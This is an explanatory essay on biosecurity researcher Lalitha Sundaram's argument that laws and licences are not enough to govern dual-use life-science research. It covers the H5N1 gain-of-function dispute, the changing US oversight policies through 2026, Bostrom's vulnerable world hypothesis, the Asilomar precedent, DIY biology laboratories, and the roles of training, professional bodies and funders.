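# Lalitha Sundaram on governing dual-use life-science research

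## What is dual-use research, and what has Lalitha Sundaram written about it?

Dual-use research is scientific work done for a good purpose that someone could also use to cause harm. In the life sciences, the phrase usually refers to research on viruses, bacteria and toxins, where an experiment that helps a vaccine developer may also help someone who wants to start an outbreak. Governments, funders and scientists have argued for more than twenty years about who should decide which of these experiments go ahead, and on what terms. Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that laws and licences are not enough to govern this research, because training, funding, professional bodies and everyday laboratory habits also influence what scientists do.

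### The terms and the bird flu dispute

Almost any biological finding could conceivably be misused, so policymakers use a narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC). It means life-science research done for good ends whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

Gain-of-function research overlaps with DURC but is not the same. Broadly, it is any work that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most of it raises no concern. The dispute is about the small part that makes pathogens more transmissible or more virulent. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, defines the term as the study of infectious agents or toxins that scientists have altered to increase their transmissibility, host range or ability to cause disease.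 News reports often give only a narrow definition like this one, so a headline about a ban on "gain-of-function research" can mean very different things.

A dispute over H5N1 bird flu made these terms familiar. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, reported altering the virus so that it could spread between mammals in the laboratory. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among people, which would matter for surveillance and vaccine planning. Late that year the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave the methods out of the papers. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In the spring of 2012 the board read revised manuscripts and changed its mind, and both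 journals published the papers in full.

Critics of the experiments feared that the altered virus might accidentally infect a laboratory worker or escape. Preventing such accidents is called biosafety. They also feared that someone might steal the virus, or repeat the work from the published account, to do harm. Preventing such misuse is called biosecurity, and it covers knowledge as well as material. The distinction matters in practice because a good containment laboratory makes accidents much less likely but can't prevent the misuse of a published method.

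The other difficulty was timing. Both projects had received US public money, but the argument about misuse became most intense only when the manuscripts reached the journals. By then, little was left to decide except how much to publish. Since 2012, US policy has largely been an attempt to have the risk of misuse assessed earlier, before a funder pays for the experiment.

### How the United States oversees this research

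The first US policy on DURC came out in March 2012, while the debate over H5N1 research continued. It required federal agencies to check the research they funded against two lists. One covered fifteen agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and the other covered seven types of experiment, defined by their effects, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread. A project came under review only if it matched both lists. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for the first review. A scientist flagged the project, a review committee at the institution assessed it, and the institution agreed a plan with the funder for reducing the risk. This is list-based control, meaning oversight that begins when work involves a named agent, technique or type of experiment. Scientists can tell quickly whether a rule applies, but a worrying experiment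 on an unlisted agent fell outside the policy.

The 2017 framework took a different approach for the most dangerous work. Officials had stopped funding certain gain-of-function studies in 2014 while they considered what to do, and the framework set the terms on which funding could resume. It applied to any project likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could spread widely and cause severe disease in people, rather than to a list of named agents. Those projects went to a review above the level of the funding agency.

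In May 2024 the government merged the two approaches into one policy with two categories. Category 1 kept the combination of agents and experimental outcomes, but with a much longer list of agents. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and again required a higher level of review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research, planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025.

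President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research on 5 May. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the order superseded the agency's work on the 2024 policy and that NIH would accept no more applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. In June, NIH ended support for such projects run by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended support for all others until a new policy was issued. The order had set a 120-day deadline for that policy, which took more than fourteen months.

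*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 policy and the 2012, 2014 and 2017 documents. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or carries "a substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes in a biological agent, and if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences", which covers harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The prohibition would almost certainly apply to work like the 2011 bird flu experiments, which set out to make a virus more transmissible.

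The rules no longer list specific agents, so they now cover any microorganism or toxin that could do harm. But the seven outcomes they list are nearly word for word the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy, so the US Government is only half right to describe the change as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Matching an item on the list of seven used to be one of two conditions for a review, and is now, together with a judgement about consequences, the condition for a ban.

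A second class, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, remains open to funding. It takes in work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes without a substantial risk of doing so. The route to a grant runs as follows:

- The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. If it may, the scientist and a review committee at the institution, with at least five expert members, weigh its risks and benefits before the proposal goes in.
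- If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to show how the team will keep the project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research; it cannot be a plan for doing such research safely.
- A single independent review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency then decides.
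- Once the work is under way, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year. If it turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

A scientist or institution that breaches the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that the rules do not apply to them.

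The policy uses the phrase "substantial risk" to separate research that is banned from research that needs review, but it doesn't define the phrase. It does define "the potential" for an outcome, as meaning that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but this wording also leaves room for dispute. The scientist seeking the grant is the first person to apply these terms.

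The policy binds only those who apply for or receive federal money, though institutions that take such money must also check and report relevant work that others pay for. The government strongly encourages laboratories with no federal funds to follow the policy but doesn't require them to, and it acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop this research everywhere in the country. The policy still allows purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". A separate part of the policy bars funding for any research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern abroad.

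ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected at once that the policy defines its categories so broadly that it will hold back work on infectious disease. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should instead invest in facilities and training for safe research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. The policy allows the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, which answers part of ASM's complaint, but basic research on how a virus evolves often comes years before there is any product to exempt.

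The policy has no single starting date, though both outlets also reported that it would take effect in mid-November 2026. The review body is due within 90 days (18 October), guidance from the agencies and a list of entities of concern within 120 days (17 November), and new committees, procedures and annual training at institutions within 180 days (16 January 2027). The policy's opening section, however, gives the agencies 180 days for the same guidance.

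Funding had already stopped in 2025, before the November deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps every project flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Once the guidance and the review body both exist, the suspension ends and those projects can go forward for review. The November guidance would therefore reopen a route to funding for some of them. This probably hasn't happened yet. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, has entries up to 16 November, the day before the deadline. It still lists the policy under future changes and advises researchers to watch for agency guidance. NIH did issue guidance on 13 November, but it was for a separate policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

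The United Kingdom has no single equivalent of these policies and relies mainly on general laws on genetically modified organisms, hazardous biological agents and the security of listed pathogens. Its main public and charitable funders separately ask applicants to consider whether others could misuse their research.

### Sundaram's career and writing

Sundaram worked in laboratory science before turning to these questions. She grew up in Geneva and studied natural sciences at Cambridge, specialising in genetics, according to *Dr Lalitha Sundaram* (Jesus College, Cambridge). For her doctorate in infection biology, also at Cambridge, she studied how host cells change after infection with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a common parasite.

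She then joined a project of the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh to develop an arsenic biosensor, an engineered organism that detects arsenic in water. Her task was to work out how such a product could get from the laboratory to the field. This meant studying different countries' regulations and practising responsible research and innovation (RRI), an approach that asks researchers and funders to consider social effects from the start of a project. Her first practical experience of governance therefore concerned a harmless and potentially valuable organism subject to rules written with other things in mind, whereas high-containment flu laboratories dominate the American debate.

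After a fellowship at King's College London, she moved to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival and civilisation. She is now an assistant research professor there and at the university's Centre for Pandemic Risk Management. *Dr Lalitha Sundaram*, a profile published by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes her subject as risks "real or perceived" from new biotechnologies. It lists current projects on pandemic tabletop exercises, on the overlap between biosecurity and artificial intelligence, and on One Health biosecurity, which treats the health of people, animals and the environment together.

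She has also worked inside government. The University of Cambridge announced that she had joined the new UK Biosecurity Leadership Council in September 2023, and that she would start a policy fellowship at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in October. She worked there part-time in the Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit, whose field includes the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC), the treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The council advises ministers and officials on the safe use of engineering biology. It has since become the UK Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, and she still sits on it.

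Six texts carry most of what she has written on the governance of biology:

- An article of 2021 on biosafety in do-it-yourself biology, the work that amateurs and community laboratories do outside universities and companies.
- Joint written evidence of 2022 for the UK government's biological security strategy, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*. Tom Hobson, also of CSER, led the work, and the ten other authors contributed equally.
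- A book chapter of 2023 under her name alone, Sundaram, in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*.
- A joint paper of 2023 with James Ajioka and Jennifer Molloy, which CSER lists as *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe*.
- An article on biological threats that artificial intelligence could make possible. It carries no date but cites work from 2025.
- A review of risks from 2025, written with Lara Mani, a colleague at CSER.

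The chapter is the best source for Sundaram's own position. She rejects the idea that science is outside society and that nobody can shape it, and she treats governance, self-governance and research culture as social processes that people can change. Self-governance is the rules, norms and checks that a scientific community sets for itself, such as the flu researchers' voluntary pause. Research culture is the habits, incentives, training and shared expectations that shape how scientists work. The jointly written texts are less certain evidence of her own views. Sundaram was willing to sign the Cabinet Office evidence, but it carries eleven names, so any given recommendation may not have been her idea.

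Sundaram's argument is about what surrounds the rules for DURC and gain-of-function research. None of the six is a full proposal for governing such research, and they do not include an alternative to the American definitions, a threshold above which an experiment should not go ahead, or a design for a review body. She mostly leaves readers to infer how her argument applies to a case like H5N1.

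## Why does she think control from above is not enough?

Top-down governance means control of science by governments or international bodies, through law, licensing or surveillance. Sundaram does not want to abolish it, but in her 2023 chapter she argues that people who worry about catastrophic risks from science turn to it too readily, because they see leaving scientists alone as the only alternative. She traces the habit to the scientists and philosophers who warned about nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, for example, thought a scientific society could stay stable only under a world government with a monopoly on military force. Yet the Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of the manifesto Russell issued with Albert Einstein, came to depend on national groups, each with its own way of working and raising money.

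### Central direction or the market

Sundaram describes two options in the debate. In the first, an authority decides in advance which research is safe and useful and directs scientists towards it. In the second, scientists compete in an open market of ideas, and riskier research dies out because it becomes too expensive, perhaps because of insurance.

She rejects the market in a few lines. No insurer could pay out after humanity went extinct, and she thinks much the same is true of many severe catastrophes short of that. This seems right, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns. It has no reason to charge for harm beyond that amount, so its premiums would not reflect the worst outcomes.

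Sundaram mainly contrasts her view of central control with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has set out what it would take for such control to protect the world from human inventions.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but physicists learned that only by doing the research.

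The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

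- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

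The residual matters most when a technology puts mass destruction within reach of small groups. In one of Bostrom's examples, five semi-skilled people could make a biological agent in a year, and a single release could kill billions. He doubts that changing people's values would help much. Nobody knows how many malicious users it would take for a black-ball technology to devastate civilisation; it might be one or thousands. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, Bostrom suggests that halving the number of malicious people would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers four orders, the risk falls by roughly 8%.

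He therefore turns to the other two features. Stopping every malicious individual would take constant surveillance. He illustrates this with a device that everyone wears round the neck, with cameras and microphones, and software that looks for suspicious activity. Global governance would also be necessary, because one state that refused to police its citizens could let an attack through, and because some technologies might tempt states themselves to strike first. Governments would need years to build either system, so they may be too late if they wait for clear evidence of a black ball.

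Bostrom counts his hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against them, and he does not recommend a surveillance state. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government guided by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. He also calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Sundaram acknowledges his doubts about surveillance, but she makes him sound more certain of the hypothesis than he is, as if he thought a black ball were inevitable.

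### Governance as steering

Sundaram replies that both options wrongly assume that science is outside society and that government must either restrain it or leave it alone. She has two objections to this view.

The first reason is that control from above draws a false boundary. Universities train scientists, funders pay them and colleagues judge them, and all of this affects which questions they ask and what they think they are responsible for. A rule that applies only once a technology reaches the public comes after most of the decisions that shaped it.

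Sam Weiss Evans makes a similar argument in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) and adds an example that is not in Sundaram's chapter. Researchers at an American drug company had worked for years on software that predicts whether a molecule is toxic. They had never considered that someone could use such software to design chemical weapons until the organisers of a security conference invited them to speak about misuse. They meant no harm, but nobody had trained them to think about misuse.

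Sundaram also objects that the narrow picture reduces governance to a gatekeeper, which can approve or stop research but cannot improve it. She prefers to define governance as "how technologies are shaped and steered". Under that definition, law is one influence among several, along with teaching, funding, professional norms and the way a senior scientist runs a laboratory. A well-trained team might choose a safer organism while the project is still an idea, whereas a reviewer sees only the written proposal.

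She also has a political reason to distrust a single powerful controller. Totalitarian governments have long presented surveillance as protection, and she thinks democracies can develop similar tendencies. She particularly worries that fear of extinction makes people more willing to accept such control. John Stuart Mill held that the only good reason to exercise power over people against their will is to prevent harm to others. Since no harm is greater than extinction, someone could twist Mill's principle to justify almost any degree of control.

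Bostrom names many of the same dangers, so he and Sundaram disagree mainly about where to look for a remedy. The worry also supports only part of her case against relying on top-down control. It is a strong objection to watching everyone all the time, but a weak one to other top-down measures, such as licensing high-containment laboratories or attaching safety conditions to a grant.

She argues that science is too varied, and the people in it face too many conflicting incentives, for one central approach to work. She concludes that it needs an "almost federated" system of governance, and draws a comparison with James Madison, who helped write the American constitution and wanted to balance competing factions while still serving the common interest.

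A federal constitution sets out which powers belong to the centre and which to the states, but Sundaram offers no such division for science. She doesn't settle whether the laboratory, the funder or the government should have the final say on a dangerous experiment, which is much of what the dispute over gain-of-function research is about.

### The Asilomar precedent

Her main historical example of self-governance comes from genetics. In the early 1970s researchers in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some colleagues feared that altered bacteria might spread and cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics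 or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, acknowledged that they were acting on a possible risk and had little data.

Sundaram writes that, as far as anyone can know, scientists kept to this moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's history of the episode, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, states more firmly that compliance was universal, even though many scientists protested.

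In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the work could resume. They agreed, though not unanimously, that it could under strict conditions. Laboratories would match their containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and keep deferring some experiments, including those with DNA from pathogenic organisms. NIH issued guidelines based on these recommendations in July 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from standard laboratory practice up to airlocks and protective clothing, and three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive.

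Sundaram credits the conference with laying the basis for much of the field's regulation, in America and broadly worldwide. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, instead sees its legacy as the idea that scientists should govern themselves and earn public trust by doing so.

However, she does not treat Asilomar as a model and accepts several criticisms of it. Almost everyone there was a molecular biologist. By her count, the others included a handful of non-practising lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists, who had to hold their stories. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts 16 journalists and also lists representatives of companies and government agencies. By both accounts, the public had no real part in the decision.

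The organisers also left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. They treated the new technique as a laboratory safety problem with technical solutions, and set aside how people might use it. Asilomar therefore addressed biosafety but largely ignored biosecurity, which limits its value as a precedent for dual-use research. The omission long remained part of the public memory of the event. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 made biological weapons one of their five themes.

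Sundaram also asks whether the scientists were trying to prevent stricter regulation from outside. At least one seems to have been. The biologist David Baltimore, who signed the 1974 letter, told an audience that year that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to an article on the campaign site GMWatch. He expected those responses to restrict researchers too much.

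In that respect the scientists succeeded, since none of the laws that American legislators proposed in the 1970s passed. But NIH paid for the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored the guidelines. The letter in which Berg and his colleagues announced the pause had also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and draw up guidelines. Asilomar therefore supports Sundaram's layered view better than it supports the popular story that scientists regulated themselves.

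It is weaker evidence that voluntary restraint would work today. In 1975 the technique was new and few laboratories used it, whereas today even amateurs in community laboratories can engineer organisms. A single defector can defeat a moratorium, so it is harder to maintain when more laboratories must comply. Suppose that each laboratory has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, independently of the others. With ten laboratories, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 10%. With 500, it is over 99%.

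Voluntary restraint was also easy for the scientists of 1974 in other ways. They waited about seven months for the conference, and within a few years experience with the technique showed that the dangers were minimal. We can't tell from Asilomar whether a voluntary rule would last for decades if the hazard were serious and breaking the rule would make someone's career.

### The AI community

Sundaram's second, more recent case is artificial intelligence, which she uses to show that a community can govern itself through more than a famous conference. Drawing on work by the researcher Haydn Belfield, she describes how people working on AI wrote open letters, set up research centres on ethics and safety, and made proposals to governments. In 2017 some of them met at Asilomar, deliberately imitating the biologists, and produced 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues. She notes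 the objection that lists of principles alone are not enough.

The most concrete measure came from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which from 2020 required authors to include a statement on the ethical aspects and future social consequences of their work. Sundaram calls this an important move but recognises that the pressures on researchers make it hard to do well. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist that included possible harm to society as one item among many. The case shows that a research community can create its own procedures and revise them quickly, though Sundaram offers no evidence that the statements changed what anyone chose to build.

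### The few who do not share the norms

Rules from above may still be necessary, even if Sundaram is right that they are insufficient. She can easily accept this, since her definition of governance includes national and international law and she objects in closing to "merely making stricter rules". In their joint review (*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), Sundaram and Mani point out that the BTWC has no way to verify that states comply and that its small budget may limit its effectiveness. Both are criticisms of a top-down measure for being too weak. Evans likewise says that lists of known threats have limited use but are still essential.

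Formal rules also depend on the kind of scientist she wants to train. Under the 2026 US policy, the grant applicant is the first to judge whether the research is dangerous, and someone who has never thought about misuse is likely to judge badly.

Her layered view can also answer part of the objection that Asilomar depended on a small field, because funders and journals can put pressure on people who do not feel bound by a norm. Sundaram cites the legal scholar Silja Voeneky, who argues that a moratorium can be more effective than a treaty if scientists support it and journals refuse to publish work that breaks it. This would deter academics, who need to publish, but would do much less to deter a company that keeps its results secret or a government that wants a weapon. Sundaram recognises the problem with governments and asks what place distributed governance could have under a regime that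 demands a particular technology, but she does not offer a solution.

Her own account of pathogen research raises a further difficulty. She finds little sign that the field has engaged with wider ethical and social questions beyond compliance with biosafety law, and she observes that outsiders, such as biosecurity specialists and epidemiologists, have usually been the ones to raise them. Self-governance therefore looks weak in the field that does the most disputed experiments. That is a good reason to strengthen it, but it also means that the field must rely mainly on outside rules for now.

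The hardest objection comes from Bostrom, whose argument is about the few people who don't share the norms and so aren't bound by them. Sundaram never answers it directly, but Bostrom's own paper contains part of an answer, most of which she could endorse. In one of his scenarios, an academic laboratory publishes a result in *Science*, and a blogger then explains how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. The laboratory means no harm, so a stronger research culture might have led it to choose a different experiment or publish less. Bostrom also expects that some dangerous technologies will at first need special equipment and expertise, and that closer screening of staff in a few laboratories could then delay their misuse by several years. He suggests better channels for whistleblowers, and that funders and ethics committees consider how others might misuse a result.

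All these measures work by making well-meaning scientists less likely to put a destructive tool into the wrong hands. Once the tool is cheap and widely available, they no longer help, because a code of ethics or a good supervisor will not stop someone who wants to kill millions of people. Sundaram may be right that no single solution, including surveillance, would work for long. But Bostrom at least describes what protection would require in that situation, and Sundaram proposes no alternative.

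## What can laboratories, funders, journals and professional bodies do?

Sundaram's research on self-governance concerns do-it-yourself (DIY) biology. Some catastrophic-risk researchers have worried that a "lone wolf" could engineer a pathogen in a garage, deliberately or by accident, with no university to check the work. Sundaram accepts that some DIY biologists work entirely alone, but argues that the field as a whole is very different.

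### Rules in DIY laboratories

In *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories*, Sundaram argued that policymakers should treat these laboratories as a legitimate part of science and pay attention to their norms. She drew on interviews with members of the DIY community and on laboratories' websites and codes. According to her centre's summary of the article (CSER, 2021), the questions behind it included whether an unregulated activity must be unsafe and whether regulation necessarily makes practice safer.

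DIY laboratories come under national biosafety and biosecurity law, but Hobson and colleagues found that in Britain the only formal step seemed to be registering with the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Most of the safeguards Sundaram describes are therefore voluntary. Many laboratories require members to follow a shared code of ethics, and laboratories also have their own codes of practice for everyday work. Some interview and screen applicants, and some make people work in pairs or groups so that others can see and question what they do. Members also help to run the laboratory, which Sundaram thinks makes them more alert to safety and to the group's reputation. In 2020 laboratory leaders and safety specialists published a handbook for the whole movement, with advice on topics including chemical hazards, interviewing applicants and working with children at festivals.

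An earlier article, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, describes similar rules at BioCurious, a community laboratory in Silicon Valley. Everyone who works at the bench must take a safety course, whatever their qualifications. A committee can change or reject any experiment with an organism that is not on an approved list.

The shared code of ethics is much less detailed than these local rules. According to *Code of Ethics*, a page on a DIY biology website, European and North American groups each drafted a version in 2011, and nobody has formally revised either since. The code's only biosafety provision is that members should adopt safe practices.

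Sundaram's study records what organised laboratories say they do, not how often accidents happen, so it can't show whether these laboratories are safer or less safe than regulated ones. She points out that DIY biologists have a strong incentive to be seen to behave responsibly. That probably makes them more careful, but it also gives them a reason to present themselves well on a website or to an interviewer. Membership rules also don't apply to anyone who never joins. She may well be right that the lone wolf is untypical, but people who fear one are worried about rare individuals.

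### Newer studies of DIY biology

Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023) observed in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* that earlier work, including Sundaram's, had catalogued safety efforts without examining how people handle safety problems in their own projects. They studied Just One Giant Lab, an online platform where DIY biologists tried to develop COVID-19 tests and preventatives in 2020. They analysed about 1,300 pages of material, mostly messages between participants, and interviewed 31 people.

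Anyone could propose a project on the platform, and one interviewee worried less about "evil doers" than about "incompetent doers". Within about two months of the COVID-19 programme's launch, a ten-member biosafety board had published fifteen pages of guidelines, which ruled out tests on people or animals without prior approval. The platform turned away at least one project that went beyond the board's limits. But participants disagreed about whether the board should only advise or have the power to review every project, and some of its own members doubted that the guidelines had been much use in practice. This supports Sundaram's claim that a community can quickly write its own rules. It also shows that a community of volunteers soon has to decide who can refuse a project, a question she leaves open for science as a whole.

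DIY biologists also had outside help in developing these habits. Wexler and colleagues report that the FBI paid for members to attend a safety meeting in 2012, and that a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for a three-day biosafety "boot camp" in 2019. The boot camp's two organisers later co-wrote the handbook. This outside help fits Sundaram's layered view of governance well, but makes DIY biology a weaker example of a community governing itself.

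Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Britain, Germany and Canada for *Make your own laboratory*. Canadians talked openly about laboratories in their homes and garages, while some people in Britain and Germany avoided the subject. Eireiner warns that her sample may underrepresent people who work independently or at home, which is much the same limitation as in Sundaram's earlier research. She also found that groups in all three countries were short of money and training, and that their leaders were overworked. One Montreal laboratory closed its premises indefinitely in 2022. Screening and supervision take people's time, so a lack of money is also a safety problem.

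### Why pathogen research may be different

Sundaram contrasts DIY biology with pathogen research, where outsiders have usually raised the concerns. Her sources include a 2014 call by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby for a moratorium on creating new potential pandemic pathogens. According to a Royal Society of Biology blog post, amateurs are more willing to engage with these issues than professional scientists typically are.

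Neither source includes a survey to support the comparison, and the flu researchers' voluntary pause is some evidence against it, although the pause followed objections from the US advisory board. If the contrast is real, incentives could explain much of it. A community laboratory that frightens its neighbours may lose its members or premises, whereas a university virologist may earn grants and prestige from experiments that worry outsiders. Pathogen laboratories could fairly easily copy the DIY rules on paired work or screening, but they would not have the same incentives to follow them.

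### Teaching, and the power of supervisors

Sundaram's proposals start with education, because new scientists enter every field each year and bring their expectations with them. She wants universities to teach existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, in compulsory modules designed for each scientific discipline. Engineering degrees already include ethics, and some courses in synthetic biology and computer science now do too. She thinks that without such teaching, many researchers will think of risk only as the harm an experiment might do to them and their labmates.

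Hobson and colleagues quote a draft of the World Health Organization's guidance on responsible life science, which says that practising scientists lack "a basic awareness" that others could misuse their work. They acknowledge that no large systematic survey supports this, though many small projects do. In their view, training the UK's many thousands of life scientists would take far more money over a long period than anyone has yet planned to spend. They favour active learning over lectures. Neither they nor Sundaram offer evidence that a course changes which experiments people do.

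Even a well-taught student may not be able to act on what they have learned. A PhD student in the natural sciences usually works on themes set by a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs the laboratory and controls its money, materials and equipment. Sundaram, who did a laboratory doctorate herself, stresses how unequal this relationship is. Principal investigators have their own careers and grants to consider and may not want to discuss the wider effects of their work. She suggests teaching students how to handle ethical grey areas without harming their careers. She also wants universities to treat responsibility as a core part of scientific training, so that students can work around an unwilling supervisor.

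She doesn't explain how they would do that. A student who thinks an experiment is too dangerous would need somebody outside the laboratory to tell and protection from retaliation afterwards, but she proposes neither. This gap matters because the 2026 US policy gives the first judgement about danger to the lead scientist, the person Sundaram's own account gives us most reason to worry about.

### Professional bodies, treaty meetings and pledges

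Professional bodies can reach scientists who finished their training long ago. Most already have codes of ethics, but Sundaram finds that these mainly cover conduct within the discipline, such as plagiarism, discrimination and the consent of research participants. She wants the codes to cover responsibility for global harm as well. She also wants the bodies to be open about money they take from the arms and fossil fuel industries, since some in the UK have faced criticism for secrecy.

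Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, doubts that a profession can govern dual-use research of concern (DURC) alone. She examines a dispute in which the German Ethics Council, an independent advisory body, recommended a national law on DURC, while Germany's National Academy of Sciences and the German Research Foundation preferred to rely on scientists' self-control, partly by asking existing research ethics committees to assess DURC as well.

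Salloch argues that self-regulation brings a bias against restricting research. She also argues that society lets professions regulate themselves because of their special knowledge, so their authority extends only as far as that knowledge. German ethics committees usually include a judge, a medical ethicist, three clinicians and someone who understands statistics. This is a sensible group for protecting patients in a drug trial, but none of them has to know anything about how a hostile group might use a result.

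She concludes that oversight needs both professional self-control and law. This is compatible with Sundaram's view, since Sundaram never proposes self-governance alone. Better training might also reduce the bias against restrictions, but it would do much less to address scientists' limited expertise, because a virologist who has taken a module on misuse still lacks a security analyst's knowledge.

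To bring more people into the discussion, Sundaram suggests that the office supporting the BTWC ask institutions to nominate a diverse group of scientists for the treaty's yearly Meeting of Experts. She thinks the meeting draws too much on the same people from fields already seen as risky. Hobson and colleagues make the same point and name gain-of-function virology as one of those fields. They think learned societies can help, and cite the Royal Society of Biology, which helped to organise a discussion on scientific advice before the treaty's 2016 review conference.

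Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker (2024), in *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries*, would go much further. They argue that everyone whom a pandemic could harm should have a say in how the United States regulates this research, especially people in poorer countries. Rich countries do most of the research, while poorer ones would often suffer more in a pandemic and wait years for any vaccine the research produced. When the US government asked for comments on its rules in 2023, it invited anyone to reply but said it particularly wanted to hear from research institutions and their scientists. Eyal and colleagues object that these groups have the most money at stake. They also think that most microbiologists would gain from wider participation, because only a few laboratories do this research but public distrust harms the whole discipline.

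Sundaram's proposal for the BTWC would add more scientists, which doesn't meet this objection. Her chapter has a section on the public, but there she mostly treats people as an audience to inform and as voters who can press governments and harmful industries. The joint evidence comes closer, since it calls for civil society to have a continuing part in making policy. Neither text proposes giving people outside the UK a say in what British laboratories do.

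Her last proposal for established scientists is a collective pledge. She believes many of them privately fear catastrophic risks but hesitate to say so, and it is easier to speak as part of a group. Her example is an oath from the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility, in which signatories promise to take action on climate change and speak out about it publicly. If senior virologists signed a similar pledge, it might help junior ones to raise doubts. But a pledge has less force than a DIY laboratory's code, because the laboratory can refuse membership to anyone who rejects the code, while nobody loses a job or a grant for declining to sign an oath.

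### Funders

Sundaram writes more about who funds science than about the conditions funders set. She wants scientists to be more careful about whose money they accept, because industries that add to catastrophic risk can use scientific partnerships to improve their image. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, has given more than £8.5 million to over 50 universities, and weapons companies provide most of the sponsorship for a large British science fair. At a minimum, she wants these relationships to be public and to have strong ethical safeguards. Her advice has little bearing on the experiments at the centre of the gain-of-function dispute, since public money helped to pay for the 2011 bird flu work.

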